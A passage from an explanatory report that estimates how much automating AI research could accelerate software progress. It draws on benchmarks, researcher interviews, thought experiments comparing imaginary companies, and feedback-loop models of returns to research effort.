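Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts. In about 17 hours of computing time, it could match a score that took an expert the full 40. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ greatly between tasks. If this gain held for all of a company's experiments, and compute's exponent were Greenblatt's 0.4, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

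This gain comes from better judgement, which Whitfill and Wu's headcounts don't measure. Even if σ between staff numbers and experiments really is near zero, better researchers could still get more from each experiment.

Researchers can save compute by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. *TasteVal* tested this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, given the earlier results in each series. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The models have closed about half the gap between that limit and the accuracy of guessing that each score will equal the previous one. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

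Making Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments had a less certain effect. The model became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, while total cost rose by 53%. The 95% range for the efficiency multiple is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

The 2.3-fold figure could be too high for real AI research. The tasks have clear scores that take only minutes to calculate, while researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. That comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had seen their scores, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The models also didn't have to choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component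 new to the research literature, and the models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

The figure could be too low in other ways. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Spending even a few times more on each attempt might improve the results considerably. The efficiency of leading models has also doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so recent models have mostly become quicker at reaching good results.

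The benchmark also measures efficiency with experiments run one after another. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient needs less time on the same chip. That isn't the same as needing fewer chips, because a longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result. A large company runs many experiments at once, so its gain could be larger or smaller. Every TasteVal experiment fits on one H100, so the benchmark can't show whether better judgement also reduces the need for experiments near the size of the largest models.

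## Imagined increases in labour of hundreds or thousands of times

No experiment has tested an increase in labour close to what AGI could bring, so the most direct estimates of its effect come from people who have tried to imagine such an increase. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to suppose that 30 AI copies had replaced each of their colleagues. Each copy would have the skills of the person it replaced and think 30 times as fast, so the copies would supply 900 times the labour. They would run on extra chips, so the company's compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

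Each researcher chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how quickly the company would make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time for ordinary progress | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
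| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly 35 or more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought gives the range of answers as 2 to 20, although the lowest is 1.5. These are speed-ups of overall progress, so the software speed-ups must be larger. If software accounts for half of progress, a threefold overall speed-up requires a fivefold software speed-up, and a 20-fold one requires a 39-fold software speed-up. The power law with Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 gives a 42-fold software speed-up for 900 times the labour, which roughly matches the answer of the most optimistic of the five researchers and is well above the others.

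The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress in under four months, but expected the next seven years' worth to take about three years, only twice the normal pace. Researcher 1 expected progress to start slowly and reach more than three times the normal pace by the end. One of the five thought the easy improvements would run out unless compute also grew faster. Another expected a discovery on the scale of the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

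### Why the five researchers disagreed

Most of the five thought the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so new ideas would mostly make the queue longer. Better judgement could still improve the order in which experiments run. Another researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing well could matter a great deal. A third doubted that anyone could choose much better than competent researchers already do, because experimental results are noisy.

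Forethought asked about four ways to get more out of the same compute. In the estimates below, the first three columns show speed-ups of the experimental part of a project, and the last column applies to the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
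| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about as much as for bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | very large | little |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

Researcher 2 also expected a twofold gain from each of four technical changes: lower-precision arithmetic in training, and adjustments to model design, training data and the optimiser (the procedure that updates a model as it learns). If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a 16-fold gain.

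Some of the disagreement comes from how people interpret the questions. "Bug" can mean a coding error or a whole experiment that answers the wrong question. Coding errors waste little time in large experiments, because teams usually find them in smaller trial runs, but an experiment of any size can waste a great deal of time if it answers the wrong question.

Smaller experiments use little compute, and coding them is often most of the work, so abundant labour would help most there. But some methods show no benefit on small models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

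The researchers disagreed most about allocation. One thought companies already use their chips about as well as they can, especially for large experiments. Another saw large potential gains from fixing how companies are organised, because executives become bottlenecks and teams pursue work of doubtful value. Even this researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway.

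Multiplying each person's estimates of the four gains shows how rough they are. Researcher 3's lowest figures multiply to 400, yet this researcher expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast. Researcher 5's highest figures multiply to about 1.5, but the overall estimate was 3 to 10. The four gains probably overlap, and the table omits the gain from faster coding. Still, none of the researchers seems to have reached an overall estimate by combining the separate gains.

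Some useful work would need little compute. A company could build better software around its existing models or fine-tune many specialised versions of them. One researcher thought this kind of fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by chips. The company could also organise its AI workers into teams that produce better work than any single model, then train the next model on that work.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional networks. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also gave their answers before today's coding agents existed, so none of them had worked with an AI that could run an experiment.

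The scenario may understate the effect of AGI, because the copies are only as good as the staff they replace, whereas AGI would match top researchers. But it may also understate the difficulty of coordination. Thirty copies of everyone would have to divide up the work, and one interviewee worried that they would spend their time reviewing each other's code. A real company would probably use some of the extra labour to earn money for more chips or to design better ones, but the researchers were not asked to include this.

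### Expectations in 2025 and 2026

Later interviews included more people but did not cover the size of the speed-up. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly about risks and policy. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

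Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have watched the technology improve up close, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, as some interviewees pointed out. All five of Forethought's interviewees came from such companies, so a similar group of academics might well have given lower numbers.

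Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. That skill matters most when labour is abundant and compute is scarce, since a company with millions of AI researchers would have far more ideas than it could test.

In METR's pilot study of August 2025, eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in overall AI progress. This meant that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate greatly, so most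 of the speed-up would have to come from software.

These probabilities depend partly on whether AI can take over research in time, so they don't measure only what AGI would do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that research will be automated by the deadline, and that nothing else could treble the pace. If they put the chance of a trebling at 20%, they are 80% confident that automation would cause one if it happened in time.

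METR partly separated the two questions by asking what the forecasters would think if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The experts' figure barely moved, which suggests that they doubted such projects were enough to automate research, or already expected AI to manage them. A milestone closer to AGI had a much larger effect on the experts. If a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

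The medians could easily have been different, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters also have a record of underestimating AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a late-2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey. This is a good reason to expect automation earlier than the forecasters did, but it is only weak evidence of how much automation would speed up progress.

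Kwa (2026) had three METR researchers role-play two working days with imaginary AIs that had a 50% chance of completing well-specified tasks that would take a person 200 hours. The exercise gave the researchers a more concrete sense of what would slow them down. Most thought they would have got three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. This is an estimate of uplift in their own work, not of a speed-up in AI progress, and Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated it.

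The players were soon limited by things that agents couldn't speed up. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days but includes only about eight hours of agents' work. The rest is human work, test runs and review, including ten days of waiting for access to an unreleased model and two weeks for the model's developer to check the findings. If the agents did their work instantly, the project would be less than 1% shorter.

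One player, Tom Cunningham, suggested that agents could partly solve this by predicting a reviewer's comments or an experiment's result, so that researchers could improve their work before the actual comments or result arrived. An AI company has fewer outside reviewers than METR, but it has long training runs, and a one-day run would feel like a 50-day wait to AI researchers who think 50 times as fast.

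### Three companies with the same compute

To judge what much more labour would do for a company, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how badly one would do with much less. They compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp is a future leading AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp has the 200,000 AI copies at 50 times human speed from their workforce estimate. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp in roughly the opposite way, with fewer and slower workers.

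| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | all at today's median for a leading company | mixed, as at a leading company that has hired quickly | all among the world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

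The companies' different chip counts represent different speeds of thought. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a calendar year feels like 50 years, and 10 million chips seem as slow as 200,000. SlowCorp's staff think so slowly that a year feels like a week, and the same 10 million chips seem as fast as 500 million. Measured in person-years, NormalCorp has 250 times as much labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp.

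The argument then runs as follows:

1. SlowCorp would make far less progress than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks.
2. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp improves the labour supply by at least as much as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
3. There is no particular reason why extra labour should stop helping at the level that today's companies happen to have.
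4. AutomatedCorp's software should therefore improve at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp's. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

If software accounts for half of progress, the corresponding speed-ups of overall progress are 5.5 and 10.5.

The comparison helps because people find it easier to imagine losing labour than gaining it. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast as NormalCorp must either think that SlowCorp would do surprisingly well or explain why labour matters so much less above today's level than below it. But the tenfold figure for SlowCorp is a guess, and no company has tried to work with 625,000 H100s for each researcher.

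### Differences between losing labour and gaining it

Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the difficulty of dividing work among more people by making the two changes in staff unequal. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. They treat these as roughly equivalent by using an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller workforce and 0.3 for the larger one:

(4,000 ÷ 800)^0.7 ≈ 3.1

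(200,000 ÷ 4,000)^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Multiplying by the 50-fold differences in speed gives changes in effective labour of about 154-fold and 162-fold. An exponent of 0.3 is cautious, since the harshest penalty Greenblatt had heard of elsewhere was an exponent of around 0.4. The penalty for working in parallel does not defeat the argument, partly because most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. Even if its extra staff added nothing, thinking 50 times as fast would give an 8.6-fold speed-up under the power law with an exponent of 0.55.

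Start-up time is a more awkward difference. People need time to understand a problem, so a year's work is probably worth more than 50 separate weeks. SlowCorp may look hopeless mainly because nobody can do much in a week, and Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving it two weeks instead. They also note that 50 uninterrupted years may be worth more than 50 times one year, since AutomatedCorp's researchers would switch tasks less and could adapt to their situation. But they concede that the cut from a year to a week is probably the harsher change for human staff.

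The quality of staff also changes differently. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everyone else to their level. If a few exceptional people produce most of the good ideas, losing them would hurt more than having thousands like them would help. Greenblatt and Lifland could have made the changes match by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human, but they wanted to keep to abilities that readers can imagine.

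The chips can also mislead a reader's intuition. Ordinary training runs last longer than a week, and extra chips can't shorten a run in proportion, so a literal SlowCorp might be unable to train a large model at all, however much labour it had. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this. One can instead imagine SlowCorp with 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast. It still takes some effort to picture SlowCorp failing without the chips being part of the reason, which makes the tenfold guess less reliable.

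Even if labour were cut and increased by exactly the same factor, the two changes might not have equal effects on output. A field with a hundredth of the water it needs yields very little wheat, but a hundred times the water won't produce a hundred times the wheat. The CES formula behaves this way whenever ρ is negative. The table applies the formula to the 154-fold cut and the 162-fold increase in effective labour, with a labour share of 0.5 and no adjustment for staff quality.

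| ρ | How many times slower SlowCorp is than NormalCorp | How many times faster AutomatedCorp is than NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (power law) | 12 | 13 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 6.8 |
| −0.4 | 37 | 4.2 |
| −1 | 78 | 2.0 |

Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only twice as fast can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be crippled. Even knowing that SlowCorp was exactly ten times slower would not show that AutomatedCorp would be much faster, because with ρ at −0.4 and a labour share of 0.23, the formula gives a tenfold slowdown for SlowCorp but a speed-up of only 1.8 times for AutomatedCorp. The argument therefore needs its third step, that today's companies are not at a special point on the curve.

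### Companies tuned to their present mix

Today's companies might be special because they have chosen the mix of people and chips that gets the most from their money, while SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp both depart from that mix. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI research has already coped with the enormous growth in compute since 2012. They add that companies haven't really chosen their mix, because they can't hire researchers who think 50 times as fast at any salary.

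A critic of the thought experiment answered that compute had grown over many years, which gave researchers time to change how they worked, whereas SlowCorp's ratio of chips to researchers would change overnight. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, but its tools, habits and training methods would suit a company with 2,500. A company that had always had so little labour would have automated the search for good training settings long ago, and designed its largest runs to finish in a day. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the critic found it impossible to guess by how much.

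This objection weakens the evidence from SlowCorp, because some of its imagined slowness comes from sudden change rather than a lack of labour. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but its researchers would have 50 years of thinking time per calendar year, so replacing those methods might take only a few weeks.

### Slow aliens and Bob

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the third step mainly with a thought experiment about aliens who have as much compute as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. For them, a company like NormalCorp would be the imaginary automated one, and moving to it would speed up their progress enormously. An alien who argued that more labour would no longer help would be badly wrong. Unless we can tell that we aren't in the aliens' position, we should expect more labour to help us about as much as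 it would help them.

In a separate exchange with Tom Davidson, Greenblatt makes a similar argument against the CES formula. Greenblatt imagines a world with today's chips and a single AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal shares for labour and compute, the formula implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could not make progress even six times as fast. Yet today's companies obviously make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would. Greenblatt makes the same point with a world of thousands of researchers and one abacus, where the formula would greatly underestimate the value of modern chips.

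Davidson replied that Bob would have no reason to assume equal shares. Bob can't use the chips that already exist, so more of them would be almost worthless, and Bob would notice. A calculation supports this reply. On a curve with a ρ of −0.4 and equal shares at today's mix, where a staff of 4,000 supplies 40,000 times Bob's labour, labour's share at Bob's point is 0.99 and the ceiling is more than 40,000 times Bob's pace. Bob assumed the wrong share, so the story shows that equal shares need evidence, but it doesn't refute the formula.

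The aliens could avoid the same mistake by measuring labour's share correctly. If SlowCorp's 154-fold shortage of labour described their whole world, that share would be 0.88 on this curve and the ceiling would be about 210 times their pace, so they would predict large gains from more labour. A human economist who measured a share of 0.5 would predict a 4.2-fold speed-up from AutomatedCorp, and both predictions could be right.

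### What requests for compute reveal

Researchers keep asking for more compute, which Davidson takes as evidence that we are not in the aliens' position. The aliens wouldn't ask for more, because they wouldn't have time to write the code for the experiments they could already run. Companies also pay the best researchers extremely well, so labour seems to be scarce too. Davidson takes the scarcity of both as support for roughly equal shares. It may be a strange coincidence that labour helps a great deal up to our level and much less beyond it, but on this view we can check that it has happened.

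Greenblatt thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if compute and labour were in balance just now, because compute has grown much faster than labour. Greenblatt and Lifland also argue that anyone who concludes from today's research that labour is close to its limit must believe that SlowCorp's researchers would have seen something different. General comparisons with other industries don't help, because the aliens could make the same comparisons and be misled. Only a detailed understanding of how AI research works, or experiments that vary the amount of labour, could show that we are near a limit.

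The requests for compute are weaker evidence than they appear, because the power law also predicts them. Under the power law, compute has the same share at every mix, so even the slow aliens would want more chips. Davidson similarly thought the aliens could use extra chips. They could have them search through model designs automatically, or run every experiment at full size. Evolution produced intelligence through an enormous number of trials, without any thought. Davidson called the alien story probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling, though a sceptic could still argue that extra chips would be useless to the aliens.

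The size of the coincidence can be roughly estimated. With a ρ of −0.4, both shares stay between 25% and 75% only while the ratio of labour to compute is within a factor of 16 of the balanced mix in either direction, a range of about 250-fold. Since 2012, raw compute has grown at least 10,000 times more than the number of people working on frontier AI. If ρ were −0.4 for raw compute, one of the two inputs should have been nearly worthless for much of that time. With a ρ of −0.2, the range is about 59,000-fold, and no great coincidence is needed.

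If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, no great coincidence is needed either, because their number has changed far less than raw compute. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown a hundredfold in a decade, or only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and falling average quality. A tenfold change is well within the 250-fold range. Both people and experiments could then have been scarce all along, even with a ρ of −0.4.

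Greenblatt replies that a company with abundant labour could stop aiming for the largest possible model. It could instead plan a training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousand times smaller than the largest of the next few years, and run many experiments close to that size. Greenblatt estimates that choosing the smaller run would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The company would make that up in about five months at ten times the usual pace.

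Davidson found the strategy plausible but doubted that small models can teach researchers everything. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would probably never have led to tool use or reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to benefit from either. This is a good argument against very small experiments, but a weaker one against experiments that use 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, which could already use tools.

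Davidson also considered whether the time experiments take could limit progress, however many chips are available. If researchers must learn from one experiment before designing the next, and every experiment takes a minimum time to run, adding labour could speed up progress less and less. Davidson doesn't find this persuasive as a hard limit, because the slowdown would have to begin just above today's level of labour, and no other science seems to have reached a point where more research effort was useless. But waiting for results would limit AutomatedCorp to some extent. The story of the slow aliens leaves out this delay, because for them experiments finish almost at once.

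The first two steps of Greenblatt and Lifland's argument therefore hold up well: SlowCorp would be much slower, and AutomatedCorp would have far more labour. The claim that today's mix is not special is a reasonable starting assumption, but the speed-up can fall below the claimed "at least" tenfold if ρ is only slightly below zero. With a labour share of 0.5 and 162 times the effective labour, a tenfold speed-up requires a ρ above about −0.08. With the same increase in labour and a share of 0.6, a ρ of −0.2, the bottom of Forethought's preferred range, still gives an 11-fold speed-up. Better researchers would increase both speed-ups, and waiting for experiments would reduce them.

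## How a modest first speed-up could compound to tenfold in simulations

A company whose software progress speeds up only threefold when AGI arrives could still reach a tenfold speed-up later, because better software adds research labour, which improves the software further.

### Why r above 1 means acceleration

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with a formula that economists use for innovation:

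dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement, or the pace of progress:

pace = E^λ ÷ A^β

When labour increases suddenly, before A has had time to change, this is the same power law with λ in place of the labour share s.

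Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Doubling A then multiplies the pace by 2^λ because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β because further ideas are harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

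The loop is weaker while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues put the return in 2026 at about 9% per ECI point, below their 15% threshold. The estimates of r below are for a company that has already automated its research.

### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, the gain from extra labour must cancel the loss from harder ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. If software doubles 1.5 times while the number of researchers doubles once, r is 1.5.

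Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of papers in each field as a proxy for research labour and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, so progress there might not accelerate at all.

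Papers are a crude measure of effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that inspired the residual connections language models rely on. The data on progress are also thin, with only one average growth rate for each field.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while they put growth in the efficiency of language-model training at about threefold. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. With a weight of two thirds on compute,

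r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. In a loop driven by software alone, labour grows but the stock of chips doesn't. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour's share of research is one third, every estimate of r should be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop slows down.

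In their Forethought simulation, Davidson and Houlden deduct much less for compute. They get their central value for r by making five adjustments to an estimate for computer vision.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more able as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
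| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up before AGI arrives | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Replacing the step from 4 to 3 with Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut, and keeping the rest, gives a final r of about 0.5. Forethought defends its smaller cut by arguing that growing compute never let companies run many more near-frontier experiments. But if such experiments are the scarce input, extra labour may achieve little.

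### Tenfold after 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop could run if nothing obstructed it. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings.

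For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast software has recently improved the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Most of the acceleration comes late. The pace takes more than nine months to double and 15 months to reach fivefold, then passes tenfold two months later. The time to tenfold is directly proportional to the length of the first doubling. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of eight months for language models, which excludes improvements made after the main training run, and settles on about six months when they are included. A first doubling of six months would lengthen the time to tenfold from 17 months to 23, and one of eight months would lengthen it to 30.

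The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AGI arrives. If AGI initially tripled the pace of software progress, the first doubling would take six weeks, and the pace would reach ten times today's in under five months.

Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means tripling the labour makes progress 4.7 times as fast (3^1.4). That is hard to believe of researchers who work in parallel and share the same chips. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 gives a 1.8-fold speed-up for the same tripling. Ho and Whitfill agree that a λ above 1 is unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is still about right.

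Growing compute may be part of the reason. Suppose a field's labour triples while its compute grows tenfold, and the true exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The pace then rises 5.2-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Anyone with data only on labour would estimate λ at about 1.5. Chan and colleagues warn that this confusion would also make estimates of r too high, particularly if some methods work well only in large training runs.

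Even if the ratio is right, a smaller λ makes acceleration much slower. The table varies only λ, keeping r at Chan and colleagues' value and the first doubling at 4.5 months. The lowest λ, 0.3, is Forethought's central estimate for researchers working in parallel.

| λ | Speed-up from three times the labour | Doublings of software before the pace is tenfold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 17 months |
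| 0.55 | 1.8 | 22 | 3.4 years |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 40 | 6 years |

Forty doublings would make software a trillion times better, which may not be possible. So the 17-month figure depends at least as much on the implausible value of λ as on r.

### A simulation in which software has a limit

Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a lower λ and stops progress at a limit. It keeps compute fixed and starts from a 900-fold increase in labour, the same increase Forethought asked its interviewees about. It repeats the loop many times with randomly drawn values.

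| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ for parallel labour, with compute fixed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought's numerical estimates of the first speed-up were mostly above eightfold. Its five interviewees' direct answers implied about tenfold for software, while their estimates of particular gains implied 28-fold. A power law with a penalty for parallel work gave 15-fold. Forethought set its middle estimate lower, partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before AGI arrives.

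Estimates of how much more efficient AI training could become are mostly guesswork. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while Forethought assumes that training the first AGI will take 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts this efficiency gap at two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). It adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, and a person studying AI spends much of that time on other things.

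The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude far exceeds anything seen so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms made training a model to GPT-2's level 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three orders of magnitude. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

Forethought reports the results as years of overall AI progress compressed into a shorter time. It assumes that software accounts for half of progress, so to fit three years of progress into one, software must improve six times as fast as before. The table's last column shows how often the first speed-up, drawn from Forethought's range, would have been high enough alone.

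| Progress achieved | Average software speed-up needed | Probability in the simulation | Probability that the first speed-up is already this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth in 1 year | 6 | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth in 1 year | 20 | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth in 4 months | 18 | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth in 4 months | 60 | 12% | 0% |

Compounding barely changes the odds over a whole year, because the runs that accelerate are roughly balanced by runs that slow down or reach the limit. It matters much more for short bursts. Compared with the first speed-up alone, it about doubles the chance of software moving 18 times as fast for four months.

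The probability of a tenfold software speed-up that lasts at least four months is therefore at least 41%. But 42% of the simulation draws start at tenfold or more, so much of that probability comes from the range assumed for the first speed-up. These results are weak evidence that a modest start can grow to tenfold.

Forethought also ran a version in which AI's contribution rises gradually over five years, from a 10% boost to the full speed-up. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. Forethought thinks the increase came from two other changes, a higher central r (1.7 instead of 1.2) and more distant limits, which it made because the simulation started from less advanced software. The higher figure therefore may not support the idea that small early speed-ups lead to large ones.

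### When the loop fades

If r is below 1, the first speed-up wears off. With r at 0.6 and λ at 0.3, software that starts improving at eight times the old pace would slow to four times that pace in about two and a half months, and to twice that pace in under eight months. By then the software would still have doubled ten times, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

This is what happens with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, lets compute keep growing at a constant rate after AI has taken over the research. More chips run more AI researchers and train better ones, so research labour grows faster than a human staff would. The feedback loop then multiplies the effect. A 1% improvement in software brings about a further r% through the extra labour, that brings r² % more, and so on. If r is below 1, the series adds up to

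1 + r + r² + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Feedback doubles the pace when r is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when r is 0.9. Whether r is just below or just above 1 therefore matters less in practice than the word "explosion" suggests, at least while chips keep arriving.

Davidson's best guesses for the inputs give a 3.3-fold speed-up in software and a 2.1-fold speed-up in overall progress. Those inputs don't include the size of the first jump in labour. When r is below 1, a one-off jump makes software better but has no lasting effect on its growth rate, because once the extra ideas are found, the remaining ones are harder to find. The lasting speed-up depends on how fast labour grows after the jump. So a company could move eight times as fast just after AGI arrives but, a year or two later, settle at about three times its original pace.

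### The time each round takes

The formulas above assume that every improvement in software immediately produces more or better researchers. Some improvements come close to this, such as code that runs an existing model faster. Others reach the researchers only when the company trains a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. By the end of their calculation, software is doubling every two weeks, which is much less time than such a run would take.

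In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what difference this delay makes. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. In an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, then run on the faster computers and do the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings, compared with only two if each round always took two years.

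Ord shows that progress can become infinitely fast in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. With a fixed generation time, progress can still accelerate if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but more slowly. If the AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' calculation received all the accumulated improvements once every three months and stayed the same in between, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, instead of 17 months.

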